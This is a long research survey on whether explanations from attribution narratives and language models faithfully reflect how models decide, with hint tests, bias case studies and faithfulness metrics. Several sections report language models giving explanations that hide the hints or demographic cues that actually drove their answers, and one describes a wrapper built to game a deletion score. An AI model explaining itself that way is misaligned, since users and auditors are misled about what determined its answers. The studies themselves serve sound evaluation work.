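Errors that depend on a feature's value are more common in groups where more people have that value. In the Saudi data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o mini stated the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap by age was similar, with 34% correct for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones.

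To find the source of such gaps, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated each narrative with the person's sex, age, race or health included in the prompt, left out, and changed. Relabelling the younger employees as older barely changed accuracy for them, which went from 34% to 32%, because the language model was making the same mistake about everyone with that amount of experience. Removing the labels therefore does not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o mini got 96% of values right for women when the prompt included the protected attributes and 84% when it did not.

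The study found 19 significant gaps in faithfulness, none of them in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, but those two models' narratives still differed between groups in content and tone. In 38% of its narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it used up part of a 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 15% of the features outside the top three when race was in the prompt, and 28% when it was not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls in the student data, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference.

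Only the two most expensive models, with the protected attributes withheld, showed no significant gap between groups on any measure. Because a template's wording is fixed, people with the same attributions would get explanations with the same tone and length. A template could still serve some groups worse if, for example, a stored phrase was misleading for a type of job that more women hold.

### A writer with critics

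In He and Martens' method, from March 2026, the language model revises its narrative in response to criticism. An evaluator extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. The language model then receives a list of errors, such as a feature with the wrong direction, and tries again. Some versions add a critic that states the corrections, and some add another that suggests ways to improve the flow.

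The researchers tested this on 100 narratives about students, football matches, loans, diabetes and strokes, each covering four features. They deliberately started with the worst of four batches. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and no critics beyond the evaluator, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Weaker models benefited from the explicit corrections. With DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, 14 narratives remained unfaithful without the corrections, compared with 5 when they were included.

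Adding the critic for flow undid most of the gain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two versions that included it still had 28 and 25 unfaithful narratives after two revisions. To make the text read better, this critic would suggest grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance, or reversing the direction of a feature's effect to suit common sense.

Some of the remaining errors were mistakes by the evaluator, which misread vague wording such as "slightly" and "minor". When the researchers replaced it with a majority vote among five language models, the best version had only one unfaithful narrative left. But the same evaluator guided the revisions and counted the errors, and the researchers did not check the narratives it passed, so any errors it missed would have gone uncounted. They argue that such misses are rare because earlier tests of a similar evaluator found none.

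The evaluator also checks only what the table contains. One football narrative correctly reports 13 attempts on goal and adds that the team created chances but "lacked finishing". This may be true of the team, but nothing in the SHAP table shows that the predictive model used it.

### What readers gain

The case for narratives depends on whether they are more useful to people than the raw table. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which general users found SHAP narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better with them. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found that laypeople gained the most from added text. Even generic text helped them, and text adapted to their background helped more. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*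 (2026), which concerns fake reviews, people rated explanations written by a language model above highlighted words on all six measures of quality.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model writes an explanation from the SHAP attributions, the patient's notes and a small store of clinical knowledge. These narratives scored much higher than the SHAP results written out as text (0.807 overall, compared with 0.558) on measures the researchers call human-aligned.

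A second language model gave all of those scores, and the researchers plan to ask clinicians later. Nearly all of the narratives' advantage came from plausibility, usefulness and help in making sense of the case. The faithfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. The narratives also drew on notes and medical knowledge that the SHAP text lacked, so better wording may account for only part of the difference.

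A language model is a doubtful substitute for human readers in judging explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and language models ranked several kinds of explanation and agreed only on the position of the baseline. People ranked highest a kind whose statements about their preferences and about the system could not have been correct, which is a reason to distrust human ratings too, at least as a sign of faithfulness.

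Narratives do less well when researchers measure what readers can do with them. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models predicted whether a model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP alone and 58% with SHAP and a narrative, a difference that could easily be chance. Always guessing "rise" would have been right 47% of the time.

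Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict, with help from GPT-4o, whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass. Adding a narrative made people follow the AI's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. The narratives justified GPT-4o's own predictions and did not come from an attribution table, but a persuasive account of a table could well have the same effect.

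None of these studies tested narratives on human readers against a fixed template filled from the same table. NEURON's SHAP text comes closest, but only a language model judged it. Cedro and Martens note the common view that templates sound rigid and unnatural. Experiments on other systems had mixed results. People preferred generated text to Zhang and colleagues' list of checks, but found LeMasurier and colleagues' templates for robot failures easier to understand than generated explanations. A lender that already calculates attributions could run the missing comparison cheaply by showing some people the template and others the narrative, then asking both groups which changes would have led to approval.

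## Language models that explain their own answers

Researchers can compare a narrative about a credit model with the attribution table behind it. A language model's explanation of its own answer usually comes with no such table, but a partial record exists for one simple sum. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the approximate total while another, running in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its response described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

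Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from text people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, its explanation has much the same origin as the Frogger network's sentences, which came from what human players said.

Many tests would miss this mismatch. Carrying the 1 gives the right total for any sum, so someone who believed the explanation would correctly predict that the model would answer 94 to 36 + 58, even though the model calculated it differently. The researchers found the difference only by looking inside the model, which took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words and captured only a fraction of the computation. So for most answers, researchers have to test explanations without looking inside the model.

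### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

The explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. Many language models also write out reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. This reasoning can affect the answer because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it.

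Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add only one word before each reset. The words on the board are essential because nothing else carries over. But they need not record the mental arithmetic done between resets, and the writer could use a private code. In symbols, if *Sₖ* is the text after *k* steps and M is the model, then

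*Sₖ₊₁* = *Sₖ* ⊕ M(*Sₖ*),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end.

Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and each depend on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program has to write down the five numbers before it, but those numbers don't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back. Its notes would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and they would work just as well.

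The example shows that text can be necessary for an answer without explaining how the program reached it. It can't show how often this happens in language models. For that, Levy and colleagues rely on other researchers' experiments and conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. This is too sweeping, since Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful cases in a single model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found an internal representation of one of them, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

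The order of answer and explanation also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change how accurate a model's predictions are. A bank that adds "explain your decision" to its prompt may therefore change the model's decisions as well as get explanations for them.

### Hints that change the answer

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether it reports the influence of a hint. They give it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

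Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Biases like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models often generated reasoning supporting the wrong answer without mentioning the pattern that had led to it.

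Neither of the models above was a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran hint tests on two that were. Even with longer reasoning, both models usually left out a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They picked a random answer other than the model's original one and hinted at it in one of three ways:

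- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought this was the answer.
- The answer appeared in metadata, labels of the kind that software reads.
- Black squares marked the right answers in the worked examples and the hinted answer in the question.

In at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched, the reasoning did not mention the hint. For metadata and black-square hints, the figure was close to 100%. Another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' labels only 80% of the time. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but it is clear enough that the reasoning usually omitted the hint.

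Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. They can only score cases in which a hint changes the answer, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that newer models are less easily swayed. If a model ignores every hint, researchers have nothing to score, even if its explanations are unfaithful in other ways.

### When a missing hint is an omission

Zaman and Srivastava dispute what these results mean. They argue that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few paragraphs of text have to leave out most of a large network's computation. Such reasoning could be sound but not complete, in Kulesza and colleagues' terms.

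To test this, they generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If *n* responses switched and *c* of them mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The researchers reasoned that extra samples would eventually reveal a hint that the model had left out for brevity, but would not help if the reasoning was truly unfaithful.

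Gemma 3 4B's result for the professor hint rose to almost 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two models' results stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-squares hints, so these results support the argument from incompleteness for only one of the three hints.

Even the 0.9 is possible if few individual responses mention the hint. Suppose 64 responses switch and 8 of them mention the hint. A single response then has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 91%. The measure shows that the model can produce a response that mentions the hint, but a user normally sees one response and cannot tell what the others would have contained.

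Their other evidence is more persuasive. Even when the reasoning did not mention the hint, the hint changed the reasoning, which then helped to change the answer. The reasoning was therefore more than an excuse added after the decision was settled. Many of the responses that fail the hint test also pass other tests of faithfulness.

How much the omission matters depends on what the reader needs. A student can check whether an argument is valid without knowing about the professor. But an auditor who wants to know what determined the answer needs to know about the professor above all, much as a US lender may not leave out a principal factor when explaining a refusal. If the text presents some other consideration as decisive, it also makes a false claim.

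### Comparing what matters with what the explanation mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a test for such false claims that does not need a planted hint. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations never mentioned gender. One explanation from before the swap cited the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, and one from after it cited the older applicant's experience.

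The method measures two things for each *concept* in a question, such as the applicants' ages or genders. The *causal effect* is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = average over alternative values of D(P′ ‖ P).

P is the original distribution of answers, P′ is the distribution after the change, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. For the nursing question, the swap raised one applicant's share of the answers from 26% to 70% and lowered the other's from 74% to 30%, so the effect of gender is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, which was zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in a question.

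Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. The table gives the average scores, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

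The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, so a doctor checking these explanations would have looked for errors in how the model used her vital signs rather than her mental state.

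The bias questions show why a single score can mislead. In one, the model must say which of two men is incompetent, a rich man checking an oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. All three models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the GPT models' explanations gave ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered training against biased answers, and the explanations left this out. This pattern was stronger in GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid actual bias. GPT-3.5 had the higher score, although its failures were arguably more harmful.

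The method relied on GPT-4o to identify the concepts and rewrite the questions, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. The method can also miss a concept's effect if other concepts in the question reveal the same information.

Models may do even worse when asked about their behaviour in general. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of figures. They then asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the replies with SHAP values calculated from its predictions. The best model's replies matched for 57% of features on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the models responded to associations with words such as "profit" or "cash". The prompt's wording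 may also explain some of the mismatches. It asked about a feature's impact on "the classification task" rather than on the model's own predictions, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly describing how a feature relates to bankruptcy in the real world.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The researchers gave 18 language models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, such as whether a patient has heart disease. They then found another case in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted the answer to this second case, once with the explanation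 of the first answer and once without it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, they remove 8 of every 30 mistakes, a gain of about 27%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, all 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The second cases came from real data, so the test avoids the odd sentences that result from inserting random words. By subject, the gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Part of the shortfall from 100% is unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that Qwen3-32B could have reached 78%, but it reached only 36%.

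An explanation might help simply because it argues sensibly for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
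| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide. The Gemma models write no reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading earlier reasoning.

The advantage is real but small. An outsider's explanation provided around nine-tenths of the benefit in each family, so most of the improvement does not depend on information that only the model's own explanation could provide. The explanations may still be faithful, because models trained on similar text may well judge heart disease by similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation would also be largely true of another. But a high gain alone is weak evidence that a model's explanation describes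 its own computation.

The average also includes cases, 5% to 15% depending on the model, in which the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

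That case resembles the nursing example, but it was not typical. In income prediction, changes in education and occupation were more likely to make an explanation misleading than changes in sex, race or age. The researchers think most failures occur because relevant criteria are hard to put into words, not because of hidden bias. Matton and colleagues designed their bias questions to bring out the opposite pattern, so both findings can be right.

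GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable models in the test, date from late 2025. The leading models of December 2026 are much more capable, but their explanations are not necessarily more faithful. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend.

### Training models to explain themselves

Cheah and colleagues' reward for mentioning influential words made explanations more faithful, but the improvement barely carried over to other kinds of insertion. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found somewhat better generalisation with a simpler method. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to give an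 explanation based on that word, in one of three styles:

- *Attribution*: name the most important word.
- *Redaction*: repeat the text with that word blanked out.
- *Counterfactual*: change one word so that the answer would be different.

An explanation passed if making the change it described altered the model's answer. Training on explanations raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. The larger of the two models improved at explaining its judgments of whether a social media post was positive or negative, with pass rates rising from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct answers to the task brought little or no improvement, so the gains came from training on the explanations.

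Most of the pass rates are still below half, but the test is strict. A word can matter a great deal even if removing it does not change the answer, just as low income mattered to our loan applicant even though a higher income alone would not have brought approval. Even the attribution-style explanations that the researchers built for training passed only about a third of the time.

Training in one explanation style often improved the others. Only attribution transferred reliably to new tasks, and the gains were modest. After training on social media posts, the pass rate rose by 7 percentage points on judging whether one sentence implies another and by 4 on sorting news. The models were several years behind current ones, and explanations of a single word are far simpler than the paragraphs people usually read.

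Zaman and Srivastava warn that models trained to mention hints may learn to do so without becoming more faithful about the rest of their reasoning. Developers can guard against this by testing the models on influences that were not used in training.

### When explanations create false trust

Users can rarely run such tests, so they have to judge an answer from its explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw eight answers with one of five kinds of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct.

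| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw nothing, so the reasoning seems to have helped. People who saw one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers, but the difference was about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance with 25 people per group. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides, though that comparison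 is also small.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after seeing R1's answers, so the text that participants rated most helpful had the least connection to how R1 worked.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other studies in which people found explanations of wrong answers persuasive. They recommend that people evaluate a model's explanation as an argument, as a doctor might evaluate an explanation from Rex. This works if the reader knows enough to find the flaws, but the participants in this study mostly did not.

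### Moxia: letting the model read and a program calculate

Another approach is to give the language model less to explain. Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, describes a system for mathematics problems in which the language model does not work out the answer. It handles a problem in four steps:

1. A *router* matches the wording against stored patterns and selects one of 5,741 specialised routes.
2. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrites the problem in the short format that the route requires. About three-quarters of the routes skip this step and read the text directly.
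3. An ordinary program calculates the answer and records its steps.
4. A *renderer* turns the recorded steps into prose. It has no access to the problem or to a language model, so it can't add a step.

One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. The language model contributes only "n=7 k=3". The program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, which leaves four gaps, and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three in different gaps, giving 6 × 24 = 144. Like MYCIN's explanations, and unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1, the printed explanation gives the steps the system carried out.

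On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a standard benchmark, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and none incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 220. The same language model alone got 159 of 1,187 algebra problems wrong. However, Bruno designed the routes around MATH's problems, including the test problems, and acknowledges that the result is not evidence of how Moxia would perform on unfamiliar ones. Most routes cover a single form of problem, and someone had to write a program for that form.

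School word problems rarely fit the specialised routes, so Moxia mostly used two general ones, and wrong answers appeared.

| Test set | Problems | Answered | Correct | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 277 | 265 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,100 | 929 | 84.5% |
| GSM-Hard | 1,319 | 921 | 630 | 68.4% |

The main weakness is the reading step. Suppose Tom has 12 apples, 3 more than Ann, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The right answer is 12 + 9 = 21. If the language model misreads this as Ann having 3 more than Tom, the program calculates 12 + 3 = 15 and 12 + 15 = 27, and the renderer prints exactly those steps. The arithmetic is correct. As Bruno notes, the explanation is faithful to the calculation, but the answer is wrong.

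A formal proof doesn't remove this weakness. For 3,142 of the correct MATH answers, Moxia also produced a theorem that the proof checker Lean accepted, but each theorem assumes the language model's reading is correct. The code that writes the theorems can also make mistakes. When Bruno first checked the theorems for all the answers, seven failed, and two of those were false statements attached to correct answers. One of the two was missing a coefficient. He repaired them, but the failures show that a routine can misstate a calculation even when it uses the same data as the calculation.

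The printed steps can at least show errors made after the reading step. In an earlier version, a user asked for the chance of rolling more than 4 on a die. The language model transcribed this correctly, but the program had no rule for "more than", so it counted zero matching outcomes and answered 0 instead of 1/3. A user who saw "matching outcomes: 0" could have spotted the mistake without knowing the code.

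A misreading is also easier to find in Moxia than in a language model's free-form explanation, because the system keeps the transcription. Anyone who compares "Ann has 3 more than Tom" with the original problem will see the error. The recorded steps don't show why the language model misread the sentence, because they begin only after it has finished reading.

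## Checking the tests against models whose reasons are known

Moxia's program records what it does, so anyone can compare its printed steps with its calculation. The language model that reads the problem leaves no such record. It performs billions of multiplications, and nobody can say which short summary of them would be the true reason for an output. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, which can be wrong. To check these measures, they build models whose reasons they know in advance and see which methods and measures detect those reasons.

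### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used deletion measures. Let m(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for a text *x*, let *r* be the words that the explanation selects, and let *x* \ *r* be the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(*x*) − m(*x* \ *r*)

sufficiency = m(*x*) − m(*r*).

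Suppose a model labels the review "Great acting but slow" as positive with probability 0.90, and the explanation selects "great". Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only "great" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good signs because they mean the prediction depended on the selected words and little else.

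For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compare this average with the one for random scores. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores.

Deletion can give the wrong verdict when either of two inputs is enough to produce the decision, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* Our first loan applicant would still be refused with a higher income because of the debts, so "income" gets a comprehensiveness of zero even though it is the only input the program checked when it refused the loan.

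Deletion also produces texts unlike any the model normally receives. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by wrapping a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, only the selected words, or the review without them. The wrapper passes on the classifier's normal output for a full review but sets the confidence in the original label to zero when the selected words have been removed. The comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier did exactly as well on ordinary reviews as before. Even randomly selected words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unwrapped classifier.

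Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, but training a model to maximise the score might produce something similar. A deletion score is therefore safer as a check on a finished model than as a training target.

### A score that stayed at 0.62

A deletion score can also fail without any manipulation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME explanations of models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the *k* highest-ranked features with their averages and calculated

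F*ₖ* = 1 − |f(*x*) − f(*x* without the top *k*)| / |f(*x*)|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Two of the models, XGBoost and a random forest, combine many decision trees.

| Model and method | 3 features removed | 10 | 41 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
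| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

XGBoost's score was the same whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence. If a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, removing features may shift them by about the same fraction, whichever features are removed.

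Another possibility is that the final scores don't depend on the rankings. By the formula, a score of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38%, for example from 0.90 to about 0.56. Once 82 of the 83 features have average values, so little of the original case remains that the ranking no longer matters, which is why SHAP and LIME end at nearly the same score for each model. XGBoost reached its final score after only three features were replaced. The model may have relied only on those three, which would mean both rankings were excellent, or replacing almost any three might have had the same effect, so that the score contains no information about the rankings. Replacing three random features would show which explanation is right, but the audit's results include no such baseline.

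The researchers also seem to read the score backwards. They write that a value near 1 means removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when nothing changes. An explanation that listed three features the model ignored would therefore score 1. They take LIME's 0.984 for the neural network as evidence that its top three features were important, yet by the formula, removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average.

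### Inserting a word and looking for a mention

Deletion measures need a list of selected words. Atanasova and colleagues proposed a counterfactual test in 2023 for explanations written in sentences. They insert a word into the input and count the model's new explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention the word.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identify two problems with this test. A model can pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also ignores any change that leaves the top answer in place, so a shift from 49% to 51% can count while one from 1% to 49% does not. They therefore measure an insertion's impact by the *total variation distance* between the model's probabilities before and after it,

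TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. Their score is the correlation between impact and mention across many insertions. If adding "amateur" before "acting" lowers our review's probability of being positive from 0.90 to 0.60, the TVD is ½(0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The original test would ignore this insertion because the label is still "positive", but the correlation takes it into account.

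In one real case, the language model Llama 2 70B judged whether a text about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", with a TVD of 0.70, and its new explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny. This explanation passes the test because it mentions "joyous", although the reasoning is poor.

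The two scores can rank explanations very differently. On common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out only 24% of the words that changed its answer, the best result of the three tasks. But the correlation was 0.08, the worst of the three, because the explanations repeated much of the question and mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones. On pairs of sentences like the one about horses, the explanations left out 29% of such words, but the correlation was 0.41.

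Correlation also has a weakness, described by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*: it depends on how many of the inserted words change the model's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80% of the words that change its answer and 30% of the words that don't. If half of the inserted words change the answer, the correlation is 0.50. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.23, although the explanations are just as selective. The researchers instead ask for explanations at several levels of detail and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they perfectly separate influential words from the rest. Across 75 language models, larger and more capable ones tended to do better on every measure.

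### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. A model's answer and explanation could happen to agree even if separate internal processes produced them. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

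To support this, they ran eight existing tests on 11 language models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. For Llama 2 7B, the share of explanations that passed on a single task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The tests disagreed even more on GPT-2, an old and weak model. Three of them alter a model's written reasoning, by cutting it short, replacing it with dots or adding a mistake, and count an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. A fourth paraphrases the reasoning and counts an unchanged answer as a sign of faithfulness. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, so on that task it scored 0% on the first three and 100% on the fourth.

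Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which input words contributed to the answer with which contributed to the explanation. For each word *j*, they divide its Shapley value by the total size of all the values,

*rⱼ* = φ*ⱼ* / Σ |φ*ᵢ*|,

and average these ratios over all the words the model generates in its explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. Suppose "great", "acting" and "slow" contribute 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 to our review's label and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the explanation. Then CC-SHAP is (0.14 + 0.14 − 0.01) / 0.54 = 0.5. As Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge, this is still a measure of self-consistency, because a model could use the same words for different purposes in the two steps.

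Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding a word changes the answer, the answer depends on that word in that context, and an explanation can mention or omit this dependence. They add that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. One method meant to detect knowledge in a model's internal activity picked up many features unrelated to knowledge.

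The order of the checks never changes the loan program's decision, so changing the inputs can show what the decision depends on but not which check ran. An applicant who wants to know what to change doesn't need to know that, but an engineer looking for a fault may.

### Comparing explanations with internal activity

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, tried to supply that information for questions with one intermediate step. For example, to name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". The researchers asked two small Gemma models for an answer and then an explanation. They also used a method called Selfie to translate the models' internal activity at the end of the film's title into text, once for each of seven successive layers. An explanation counted as faithful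 if the person it named appeared in at least one of the seven translations.

Only 23% of the smaller model's explanations and 24% of the larger one's passed. For about 40% of correct answers, the explanation named the right intermediate step when the translations did not contain it. The researchers call this acting as an "explainer parrot".

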